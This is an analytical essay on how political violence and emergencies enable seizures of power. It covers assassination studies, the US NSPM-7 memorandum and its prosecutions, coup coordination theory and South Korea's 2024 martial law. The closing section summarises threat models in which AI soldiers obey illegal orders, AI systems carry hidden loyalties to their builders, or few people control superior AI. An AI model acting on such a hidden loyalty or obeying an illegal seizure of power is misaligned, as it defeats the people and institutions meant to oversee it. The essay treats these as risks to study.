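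The outcomes match most closely with what the leader already intended and how independent the courts were. Göring had recruited stormtroopers as police before the Reichstag fire, Marcos already had arrest lists, and Bukele's allies had already replaced the constitutional judges. The evidence about Fujimori is weaker, though the Peruvian press later published military plans for authoritarian rule that dated from before he took office. No similar evidence has emerged about Schmidt or Andreotti.

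Early intent and judicial independence are both harder to interpret than they look. People search much more thoroughly for signs of early intent in a leader who became a dictator, and an ordinary contingency plan can look sinister afterwards. Whether courts count as independent depends partly on how the crisis unfolded. Peru's judges are classed as purged only because Fujimori had already decided to act, and the Philippine Supreme Court had a reputation for independence before 1972. West Germany's constitutional court upheld the most controversial law that came before it.

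Other differences could also explain the pattern. Marcos, Fujimori and Bukele were presidents whose constitutions barred them from another consecutive term, which gave each a reason to change the rules. Schmidt and Andreotti faced no term limit, and parliament could remove them at any time. Both governed countries where voters and politicians remembered fascism. The drafters of West Germany's constitution had deliberately avoided giving its president emergency powers like those in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution.

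Six cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. If an irrelevant feature is present in four of the six countries by chance, it has a one in 15 chance of exactly matching the four countries where seizures occurred, because there are 15 ways to choose four countries out of six. Someone who checks ten unrelated features of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match.

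### When an assassin misses

Assassination attempts allow a fairer comparison, because luck often decides whether the target lives. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders instead. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) uses accidents like this to estimate how assassinations affect a country's institutions.

They found reports of 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They excluded coups and any plots that the authorities uncovered beforehand. For their main analysis they used the 251 attempts in which the attacker actually fired the gun or set off the bomb, and estimated

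effect = average outcome when the leader died − average outcome when the leader survived.

This comparison measures the effect of the leader's death only if the two groups of countries were otherwise similar. Jones and Olken checked eight characteristics from the year before each attack, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population size differed significantly, which could easily happen by chance with eight comparisons. They also accounted for the weapon, because guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time and explosives only 7 percent.

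Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed the ruler than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow the country's own rules. Evidence of these effects remained at least ten years later. In democracies, killing the leader did not substantially change institutions, perhaps because elections, courts and parliaments make the country less dependent on one person.

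Attempts to assassinate autocrats seem to have little net effect on the chance of a move to democracy. About three-quarters of all attempts fail, and failures seem to make such a move slightly less likely, as one would expect if surviving rulers become more repressive. Because failures are so much more common than successes, their small effect largely cancels out the larger, opposite effect of successes. The estimate for failures is more speculative because it compares years with an attempt to years without one, and attempts are more common during crises.

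The finding for democracies is some evidence against the idea that a leader's murder leads to dictatorship, but it does not rule out a crackdown. The study compared murders with near misses, so it would show no difference if both led to emergency rule. The data also cover only attacks on sitting national leaders, so they leave out the murders of Moro, Buback and Schleyer. The study measured moves to or from democracy and how later leaders changed, so it could easily miss a law like the Contact Ban Act, which gave the state more power over prisoners without changing who governed.

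## Counter-terrorism powers without a declared emergency in the United States

West Germany fought the Red Army Faction with new criminal laws instead of emergency powers. Since September 2025, the US government has treated parts of the American left as a terrorist threat, mostly using existing laws and agencies.

### How relabelling works

Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce the government. There is no federal crime called domestic terrorism, and Congress has created a procedure for banning foreign groups but not domestic ones. But calling an act terrorism can change who investigates it and what charges prosecutors bring.

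Suppose protesters slash the tyres of a government van. Local police might treat this as vandalism. If federal officials call it terrorism, a Joint Terrorism Task Force, which combines FBI agents with local police, can take over the case. Treasury officials can use bank reports to look for the group's donors. Prosecutors can use conspiracy law against people who agreed to the crime but left others to carry it out. They can also bring a charge of material support for terrorism, which carries up to 15 years in prison, against people who knowingly provided money, equipment or their own labour. This charge requires no link to a foreign organisation and can apply to help with damaging federal property.

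None of this requires the president to declare an emergency, so Congress has no declaration to end and no renewal deadline applies. Defendants can still challenge the charges in court, but they may have spent months in jail by then.

### The memorandum

On 22 September 2025, twelve days after Charlie Kirk's assassination, President Trump designated antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, a domestic terrorist organisation. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025).

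Trump said he was responding to a dramatic rise in political violence. Besides Kirk's murder, he cited the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, a 2022 attempt to assassinate Justice Brett Kavanaugh and two attempts on his own life. He also cited riots in Los Angeles and Portland, a shooting the day before at a Dallas building used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and a rise of more than 1,000 percent in attacks on ICE officers.

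The assassinations and shootings were real, but the list is selective. It leaves out the June 2025 murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters. Around the time of Kirk's death, the Justice Department removed from its website a report that found far more violence by right-wing extremists than by left-wing ones, according to Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*.

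Trump claimed that the violence came from organised campaigns united by "anti-fascism". He listed anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among their common features. The attacks he cited are weak evidence of such organisation, because several of the attackers seem to have acted alone and investigators never established a clear motive for the gunman who wounded Trump in July 2024.

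The memorandum directs the terrorism task forces to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for political violence, along with funders and employees of organisations that aid it. The Treasury must trace the money, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must make sure no tax-exempt group finances political violence. DLA Piper's client briefing *NSPM-7* (2025) reports that Scott Bessent, who was in charge of both agencies, promised to use their investigative tools. The attorney general must also treat politically motivated trespass and civil disorder as domestic terrorism priorities, alongside far more serious crimes.

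In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered agencies to review five years of files on antifa. The FBI has since set up an NSPM-7 centre and begun working with the IRS to investigate nonprofit groups, according to the international relations scholar Melinda Haas in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s Global Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026). Task forces can open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry, without a factual basis for suspecting a crime. The advocacy group Defending Rights and Dissent warned that agents could use assessments to place informants inside political groups.

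Haas argues that NSPM-7 appeared, for the first time, to authorise preemptive law enforcement against Americans because of their beliefs. Its text is somewhat narrower. It tells the task forces to investigate potential federal crimes and to act within the law, so it does not make anti-capitalism a crime. But it also asks for "recurrent motivations" to direct investigators' efforts, and investigators could use political beliefs to help decide whom to investigate first.

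The administration says its target is violence, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes a plan to dismantle every stage of it. Critics see this as a pretext, and the ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argued that Trump had added nonprofits and activists to his list of the "enemy within". Both accounts may be partly right, since Trump had good reason to fear assassins but his order extends to people with little obvious connection to assassination.

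### The Prairieland case

The best-known prosecution associated with NSPM-7 concerns an attack before Kirk's death. On the night of 4 July 2025, at least 11 people went to the Prairieland Detention Center, an ICE facility in Alvarado, Texas. They set off fireworks, slashed a van's tyres and sprayed graffiti. When a police officer arrived, Benjamin Song fired a rifle, and a bullet hit the officer in the neck. The officer survived.

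This was more than a noisy protest. According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026), the group brought 11 firearms, body armour and kits for treating gunshot wounds. One member testified that Song had proposed freeing the detainees and told the others to bring rifles because he was not going to be arrested.

Prosecutors at first treated the attack as an ordinary criminal case. Shortly after NSPM-7, they added terrorism charges and began calling the defendants a "North Texas Antifa Cell", according to Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, in WBOI's *How President Trump's memo on domestic terrorism has targeted left-leaning protests*. In March 2026, a jury convicted all nine people who stood trial. Seven others had pleaded guilty.

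| Defendants | Convictions | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Song | Attempted murder, a firearms offence, rioting, material support, explosives | 100 years |
| Maricela Rueda | Rioting, material support, explosives, conspiracy to conceal documents | 70 years |
| Six others at trial | Rioting, material support, explosives | 50 years each |
| Daniel Sanchez Estrada | Concealing documents, conspiracy | 30 years |
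| Seven who pleaded guilty | Material support | 22 months to 15 years |

The explosives were the fireworks. The sentences total 562 years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Final antifa cell associate sentenced in federal terrorism case* (2026).

Patel blamed the material-support charge for turning vandalism and fireworks into 30-year sentences, but the sentencing records only partly support her. The Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* (2026) shows that the six defendants who received 50 years faced a maximum of 60. Material support could account for at most 15 of those years, so most of the maximum came from the riot and explosives charges. The 30-year sentence went to Sanchez Estrada, who had moved a box of antifa documents and was not convicted of any terrorism offence.

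The terrorism label may still have lengthened these sentences, because federal guidelines recommend much longer terms for crimes intended to promote terrorism. The Columbia Journalism Review called the sentences "unusually draconian". Judge Mark Pittman said at a later hearing that people had an absolute right to protest but not to endanger others, according to the Justice Department's *Remainder of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced for Terrorist Attack* (2026).

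Song's lawyer argued that Song fired at the ground and the bullet ricocheted. Federman and Van Horn (2026), in *What the Prairieland Jury Never Got to Hear*, report that the prison never answered requests to let a defence ballistics expert meet Song. The ricochet argument may form part of an appeal. Osibamowo (2026), in *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions*, reported that by the end of June at least four other defendants had given notice of appeal to the Fifth Circuit, one of the country's most conservative appeals courts. On 30 November, Support the Prairieland Defendants' *Transcript of the Federal Trial & Sentencing* (2026) still listed the original sentences of the nine who stood trial.

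AI surveillance seems to have played little part in the convictions. Police arrested most of the group soon after the shooting, many of them nearby. Prosecutors relied on DNA, fingerprints, chat messages, video and testimony from cooperating defendants. Evidence that the attackers had tried to avoid tracking, by switching off their phones or putting them in bags that block signals, also helped to convict them.

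### Minnesota, grand juries and trials

Prosecutors have also charged people over much less violent protests. In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Protesters followed agents' vehicles and gathered outside the Whipple Federal Building, the operation's local base.

In June the Justice Department charged 15 people with conspiring to impede federal officers. Prosecutors alleged that they had used blockades and messaging apps to disrupt ICE, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Trump's NSPM-7 Memo and How Does It Target 'Anti-Capitalism'* (2026). One defendant said the charges were meant to "quell dissent in Minneapolis". Blocking an officer can be a crime, but people also use messaging apps to organise lawful protests, so evidence that the defendants coordinated does not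 by itself show that they agreed to break the law.

An earlier Minnesota case included a charge of conspiracy against rights, which NSPM-7 tells investigators to prioritise. In January, protesters interrupted a service at a St Paul church where an ICE official was a pastor. A magistrate judge refused to approve an arrest warrant for the journalist Don Lemon, who had filmed the protest, but a grand jury indicted him and several protesters. The conspiracy charge falls under a law Congress passed in 1870 to fight the Ku Klux Klan.

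A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a serious charge. They usually hear only from prosecutors, and they usually indict. Patel said grand juries had often refused to indict protesters, while some other cases had collapsed and prosecutors had withdrawn others. In August 2025, for example, a man in Washington threw a sandwich at a federal officer. A grand jury refused to indict him for a felony. Prosecutors then charged him with a misdemeanour, and a trial jury acquitted him.

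Patel accepted that the system was partly correcting itself in individual cases, but thought the prosecutions would still discourage people from protesting. Someone who waits a year for an acquittal may well avoid the next protest.

### Surveillance of immigrants and protesters

Contracts, official documents and court filings show that federal agencies have powerful surveillance tools, but they contain much less information about how often agencies have used them on people merely because they protested.

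- *Face recognition.* ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with government records. A Department of Homeland Security document said people could not refuse a scan and that the department would keep the photographs for 15 years, even if they showed citizens. Observers in Minneapolis have said agents scanned them too. In 2025 ICE also paid for access to Clearview AI, which matches faces with photographs collected from the internet. The purposes it gave included investigating assaults on officers.
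- *Licence-plate readers.* The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined search records from Flock Safety, a company that runs a large network of plate-reading cameras. It found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes.
- *Social-media monitoring.* The State Department has used AI to screen foreign students' posts. Homeland Security has also sent technology companies subpoenas that need no judge's approval, asking them to identify people who ran accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. It withdrew some of these demands after the account holders challenged them in court.
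- *Data-linking software.* In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that combines records to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left.

Critics' most serious allegation is that the government keeps a central list of protesters. In January 2026 an agent in Maine told a woman filming him that the government had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist. Homeland Security denied having such a database. That same month Tom Homan, the president's border adviser, said he wanted a database of people arrested for interfering with immigration operations.

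The agent may have been trying to frighten her, so his remark is weak evidence that a list exists. But an agency that can search several databases at once has less need for a list.

### Attacks on AI and data-centre targets

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Federal prosecutors said the suspect carried a document that warned of AI's danger to humanity and listed AI executives. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

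Officials had watched for anti-technology violence long before this. The FBI spent 17 years looking for Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. In 2020 Homeland Security warned that conspiracy theories linking 5G to COVID-19 were inspiring attacks on phone masts. In March 2025, after arson attacks on Tesla cars and showrooms, Bondi called them domestic terrorism and the FBI created a task force. Most of the attackers seem to have objected to Elon Musk's role in government, not to the technology.

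NSPM-7 lists anti-capitalism as one of its common threads, but not opposition to technology. The memorandum's references to trespass and civil disorder could also cover a politically motivated sit-in at a construction site. A task force has good reason to investigate people who threaten AI executives, but much less reason to monitor residents who oppose a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills.

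### The Insurrection Act and the National Guard

Federal troops normally may not enforce civilian law. The Insurrection Act is the main exception, and it lets the president use the army or the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, in three situations:

- a state's legislature or governor asks for help against an insurrection;
- the president considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts;
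- violence or a conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law.

Before deploying troops, the president must order those involved to disperse. He does not need a vote in Congress, and the law sets no time limit on the deployment. In 1827 the Supreme Court ruled that the president decides whether an emergency exists, which is close to Schmitt's idea that the sovereign decides on the exception. But in 1932 the court held that judges could review what troops do once deployed.

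No president has used the Insurrection Act since the Los Angeles riots of 1992, when California's governor asked for help. Trump threatened to use it in 2020, and again in January 2026 over the protests in Minneapolis. The army put about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but Trump did not send them, and in February the administration announced that it was ending the operation there.

Trump had instead relied on a different law to take control of state Guard units. In June 2025 he sent about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines to Los Angeles over the governor's objections. A federal judge ruled in September that troops there had illegally done police work. Other judges blocked deployments in Portland and Chicago.

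The Supreme Court ruled in the Chicago dispute in December 2025. The law allows the president to take over the Guard if he cannot enforce federal law with "regular forces", and the court held that this phrase probably meant the military. Trump therefore had to show that he could legally use the military to enforce the law and that the military would not be enough, and he had not shown this. Soon afterwards he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

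The government backed down in this case, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard. The Insurrection Act would be the obvious way to do so. Governors can also invite the Guard, as the governors of Tennessee and Louisiana did for Memphis and New Orleans.

### The November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Trump declined to rule out declaring an emergency or invoking the Insurrection Act, according to The Korea Times' *How Trump could interfere in US midterm elections* (2026). Neither would have given him clear authority over voting. The Constitution gives presidents no direct role in running elections, and a Civil War-era law bars troops and armed federal agents from polling places.

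Orpett argues in *The Insurrection Act Is No Exception to the Troops-at-Polls Ban* (2026) that the ban on troops at polling places applies even when a president has wider authority to deploy them. The ban's only exception is to "repel armed enemies". The Center for American Progress says in *Presidents Cannot Distort Laws To Justify Deploying Federal Forces* (2026) that this exception would not cover a foreign cyberattack.

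The administration mostly tried to influence the elections through lawsuits. The Justice Department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their voter lists, saying it needed them to find non-citizens, and lost more than two dozen of these cases. It also asked California to set aside about 20,000 ballots from people it suspected were not citizens. The day before the vote, the Supreme Court refused to help the administration. Another lawsuit sought to delay certification of Alaska's Senate result if the Republican narrowly lost, and Trump said he had ordered that suit.

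A national-security argument might have done better, because judges defer more to presidents on such matters. Homeland Security Newswire's *A National Security Rationale for Meddling in the Midterms?* considers what would happen if the White House suddenly declared some voting machines unsafe. It concludes that the federal government has no power to recall the machines, though officials might ask judges for warrants to seize them.

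The department planned to send about 1,000 unarmed election monitors, its largest deployment ever. National Guard units under governors' control were active in five states for the elections, mainly to help with cybersecurity. The Guard said there were no plans to send federal troops to polling places, according to myportal.gr's *Εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). Around election day, a radio host asked Trump whether he would send the Guard to liberal cities whose mayors objected. Trump said he would at some point if necessary, but also that a governor or mayor had to ask, according to Mynet's *Trump'tan Ulusal Muhafız tehdidi! Canlı yayında açıkladı*.

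### How far along the chain

The United States has had political violence, wider use of counter-terrorism powers and severe penalties. People, rather than automated systems, decide those penalties. In the Prairieland case, prosecutors chose the charges, jurors convicted the defendants and judges set the sentences.

Public acceptance is mixed. About half of Americans supported trading civil liberties for protection after Kirk's death, but some grand jurors have refused to indict protesters. Most enforcers have obeyed orders, though several federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January 2026 over the handling of Good's killing. The government has surveillance tools, but there is stronger evidence that it uses them to find immigrants than to find its opponents.

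It is too early to know whether the powers will last. NSPM-7 has no expiry date. A later president could revoke it in a day, but the files agencies have collected could remain.

Up to the elections, Trump had not used the violence to close Congress, remove judges or cancel a vote, and he had withdrawn troops after losing in court. The country was closer to West Germany in 1977 than to Peru in 1992, although Schmidt worked with the opposition during his crisis, while Trump has blamed much of the violence on the left. A critic could argue that NSPM-7 already meets the broad definition of an emergency seizure of power because it goes further than the violence requires. Whether it does depends partly on whether investigators are guided by the memorandum's references to crime or by its list of beliefs. Using the Insurrection Act to overturn an election result would be a much clearer seizure of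 power, and its success would depend on whether soldiers obeyed.

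## Why a seizure of power needs many people, and what AI could change

A president who orders soldiers to close a parliament needs many people to cooperate. Officers have to pass the order down, drivers have to bring the troops, and someone has to turn lawmakers away at the doors. Each of them takes a risk, because refusing is dangerous if the president wins and obeying is dangerous if he loses.

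### Backing the expected winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied how officers choose sides during a coup, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and for that of their soldiers. Singh rejected two older theories, which Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One treats a coup as a battle, which the more skilful side wins, and the other as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

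Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because the best choice for each person depends on what the others do. Suppose an officer gains 1 if he joins a seizure of power that succeeds, loses L if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays out. If he thinks the chance of success is p, joining is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. He therefore joins when

p > L / (1 + L).

If he would lose as much from failure as he would gain from success, L is 1 and he needs a better than even chance of success. If failure means a long prison sentence, L might be 9, and he would need to be more than 90 percent sure of success.

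Staying out can be risky too. If a victorious leader would impose a punishment of size R on an officer who stays out, the officer's threshold for joining falls to L / (1 + L + R). With L at 9 and R at 10, he would join if he thought the leader had more than a 45 percent chance of winning. Threats can therefore recruit officers, as promises can, but only those who think the leader has a fair chance of winning.

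The officers' choices largely determine p. Each joins if they expect the rest to join and holds back otherwise, so a seizure can succeed or collapse depending on those expectations, even if the officers' opinion of the leader is the same. Singh's main example outside Ghana is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had more force than the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off an attack on the parliament building.

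Singh studied military coups, but the theory may also help explain Chin and Wright's finding that self-coups, which are led by leaders already in office, succeed much more often than ordinary coups. Officers are used to following a president's orders, and each expects the others to follow them too.

Orbach thinks Singh underrated ideology and civilians, partly because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases came from Ghana. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 believed soldiers would not follow them while he was alive, and their plot collapsed once it became clear he had survived. A military revolt in Tokyo in February 1936 was doomed once the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because even the rebels accepted his authority. In Turkey in 2016, crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup.

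These cases seem to refine the coordination theory more than refute it. A hostile crowd, an emperor's order or a vote in parliament can give an officer some idea of what other officers are likely to do.

### The price of protection

A ruler whose soldiers obey has a second problem. Soldiers strong enough to protect him are also strong enough to remove him, which the political scientist Milan Svolik calls the moral hazard of repression. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), he explains that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but don't have enough people or equipment to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so a dictator needs the army to do it.

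Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, dealt with this by keeping his army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. It never threatened to overthrow him, but had little to lose if he fell. When protests overwhelmed his police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help them, according to Svolik, and Ben Ali fled the country.

A government that relies on the army can also lose power to it. Cuban governments of the 1930s needed soldiers to suppress unrest, and the army grew powerful as a result. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the army's budget and vetoed a bill that would have expanded its role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

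Armies do not always win these contests. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, forced an army chief to resign in 1998, when Sharif was popular. In 1999, after losing that popularity, he tried to dismiss the next chief, and the army deposed him.

A later article, *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013), argues that military intervention is most likely when the threat of mass opposition is moderate. A ruler who faces little opposition does not need the army. One who faces a huge threat has to give the army whatever it wants, so it has no reason to overthrow him. In between, each side risks a confrontation to get better terms, and sometimes one pushes too far and the army intervenes. Svolik's data on military interventions in many countries supported this prediction.

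Almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military, according to figures cited by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). A violent crisis gives a ruler a reason to claim emergency powers, but it also makes him more dependent on soldiers, who can demand more in return. It may therefore help him less than is usually assumed.

Secret police create a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models two ways security agents can exploit their position. They can use political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or they can enrich themselves through corruption, which takes nothing directly from the ruler. In the model, the ruler is still more likely to survive when corruption is impossible, probably because agents who can get rich from bribes have less reason to spend time looking for his opponents.

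A large security budget is therefore not good evidence of a strong security service. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) showed in another model that higher spending can accompany weaker repression if corruption and similar problems get worse.

### What surveillance used to cost in people

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or about one for every 180 of the country's roughly 16 million people. It also had up to 190,000 unofficial informants, though some historians think the real number was much lower. On the higher estimate, about one in 60 people worked for the Stasi in some way.

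They opened letters, listened to phone calls, wrote reports on their neighbours and kept millions of index cards. Software can now transcribe calls, match faces and search records, so a government could do much of this with far fewer people. An informant's other work, such as winning the trust of a church group and hearing what its members said in private, would be harder to automate.

Even an organisation as large as the Stasi could not keep the East German government in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police, soldiers and militia members were waiting, but local leaders had no clear order from Berlin and held them back. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government lacked people willing to order an attack on the crowd, and it might also have struggled to find enough people to carry one out.

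### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Yoon discussed martial law for months before he declared it. Prosecutors said he met senior officials about it roughly ten times from March 2024. His defence minister opposed the idea, and Yoon later replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. At his confirmation hearing in September, Kim dismissed talk of martial law as out of date and asked whether anyone thought the military would follow such an order.

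Yoon announced martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December. No attack or riot had preceded it. He described the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, as the threat and accused it of working with North Korean communists. He complained that it had repeatedly moved to impeach officials and had cut his budget, and he later cited suspicions of election fraud.

The Constitutional Court rejected these reasons when it removed Yoon from office. It found that the assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions during his presidency, but only two of the resulting trials were in progress when he declared martial law. The 2024 budget was still in force, so the dispute over the 2025 budget had no immediate effect on the government.

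Some evidence suggests that Yoon's government also tried to create a more convincing threat. In October 2024 the military flew drones towards Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, and investigators suspected that the flights were part of preparations for martial law. A court later convicted Yoon of aiding a hostile state through the flights and sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and he has appealed, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

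Yoon's decree banned the activities of the assembly and political parties. Soldiers arrived at the assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and police sealed off the grounds. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, while others could not get in. According to the verdict, translated in The Korea Herald's *SPECIAL NOTE*, Yoon told the army's special warfare commander that there did not seem to be a quorum yet and ordered him to break down the doors and drag people out.

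The commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that he did not carry out that order. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the assembly. The defence minister wanted a military intelligence unit to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Other troops entered the election commission, took staff members' phones and filmed its computer systems.

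At 01:02, the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, including some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply, and his cabinet lifted martial law at about 04:30, six hours after it began.

The court credited this outcome to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The coordination theory predicts such passive obedience from officers who are unsure who will win. An officer who obeys slowly can claim to have followed orders if the president succeeds, and to have resisted them if he fails. The vote then made it much clearer to all the officers that the president was losing.

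Other explanations are also plausible. Many soldiers may have been unwilling to hurt unarmed people, especially while others filmed them. South Koreans also remember that soldiers killed many civilians in Gwangju in 1980, during the country's previous period of martial law. We can't tell from one case how much each reason mattered.

Yoon may have come closer to success than the short duration of martial law suggests. The assembly has 300 seats and needed 151 votes to end martial law. If police had kept out another 40 of the 190 lawmakers who voted, the motion would have failed, and hesitant officers would have had to decide whether to obey orders without the assembly having voted to end martial law.

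The consequences for Yoon and his colleagues have been severe:

- *Yoon* received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty. The appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.
- He is already serving a separate seven-year sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in July. The Associated Press's Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, explains that Yoon had bypassed his cabinet, falsified the official proclamation and used presidential guards to resist arrest.
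- *Kim Yong-hyun*, the defence minister, received 30 years.
- *Han Duck-soo*, the prime minister, received 23 years, which an appeals court reduced to 15. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of his conviction and sent the case back. He remains in detention.

Han's case concerns how much an official must do to be guilty. He had proposed the cabinet meeting Yoon held just before declaring martial law. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court ruled 9 to 3 that prosecutors had not proved Han meant to help Yoon. The court still called martial law unconstitutional and illegal, as Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports, and it left in place findings that Han had discussed cutting off power and water to critical media outlets.

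The trial court had gone further. It held that Han, as the country's second-highest official, had a duty to stop the declaration and was criminally responsible for failing to do so, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The appeals court rejected part of that reasoning. If courts did punish senior officials for standing by, those officials would have much less reason to wait and see who wins.

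Long prison sentences should make officers more reluctant to join a future attempt, because they raise L in the formula. But officers may doubt that the sentences will last. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in 1979–80, received a death sentence in 1996 and a pardon the following year. Lee reports in *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy* that Yoon's approval rating stayed above 30 percent after he declared martial law, and that 10 to 15 percent of people supported far-right calls to reinstate it and detain opposition leaders.

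### If machines did the work

Yoon depended on people who could stall. In its April 2025 report, Forethought argued that AI could eventually remove this dependence in three ways.

In the first, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him. Forethought describes a hypothetical country that buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify what they should do when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. Forethought considers such mistakes more likely in a crisis, when leaders might introduce AI under emergency powers with little oversight. Political violence could therefore contribute to a seizure of power long afterwards if it led a government to automate its forces too quickly.

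The second danger is hidden loyalties. An AI system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Forethought accepted that building a hidden loyalty into a major system without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, but expected it to become easier as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors.

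The third is exclusive access. A few company executives or officials might control systems that are better than human experts at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, while everyone else has only weaker ones.

AI could also help a ruler keep power after seizing it. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him. He would not have to give obedient machines the privileges that armies demand in Svolik's account. But the old problem of disloyal guards would get worse if AI guards could be secretly designed to obey someone else.

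### Twenty people or five

Suppose a seizure of power needs twenty people, and each independently obeys with probability 0.9. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI reduced the number of people needed to five, the chance that all of them obey would rise to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

But people do not decide independently, because they hear the same news, know one another and try to guess what the others will do. Suppose that half the time conditions favour the leader and each person obeys with probability 0.99, and the other half the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the results are quite different from those of independent decisions.

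| How people decide | Chance that all twenty obey | Chance that all five obey |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 percent | 59 percent |
| Influenced by shared conditions | 42 percent | 65 percent |
| All the same way | 90 percent | 90 percent |

The more closely people's decisions are correlated, the less a leader gains by needing fewer people. If everyone copies everyone else, he gains nothing. The calculation that assumes people decide independently therefore probably exaggerates how much AI would help him.

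It also assumes that every person is essential. If the leader needed any 18 of the 20 to obey, and each person decided independently, he would have a 68 percent chance of success, which is better than his chance with five people who must all obey. This matters because soldiers are often easier to replace than the engineers who run a complex system. An army can send a different company to guard a building, but a government might have only a handful of people who understand its software.

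### Objections and replies

One objection is that present AI systems cannot replace soldiers. Forethought agreed that all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than anything available in 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, especially at writing software, so the objection now applies less to analysts and clerks than to troops.

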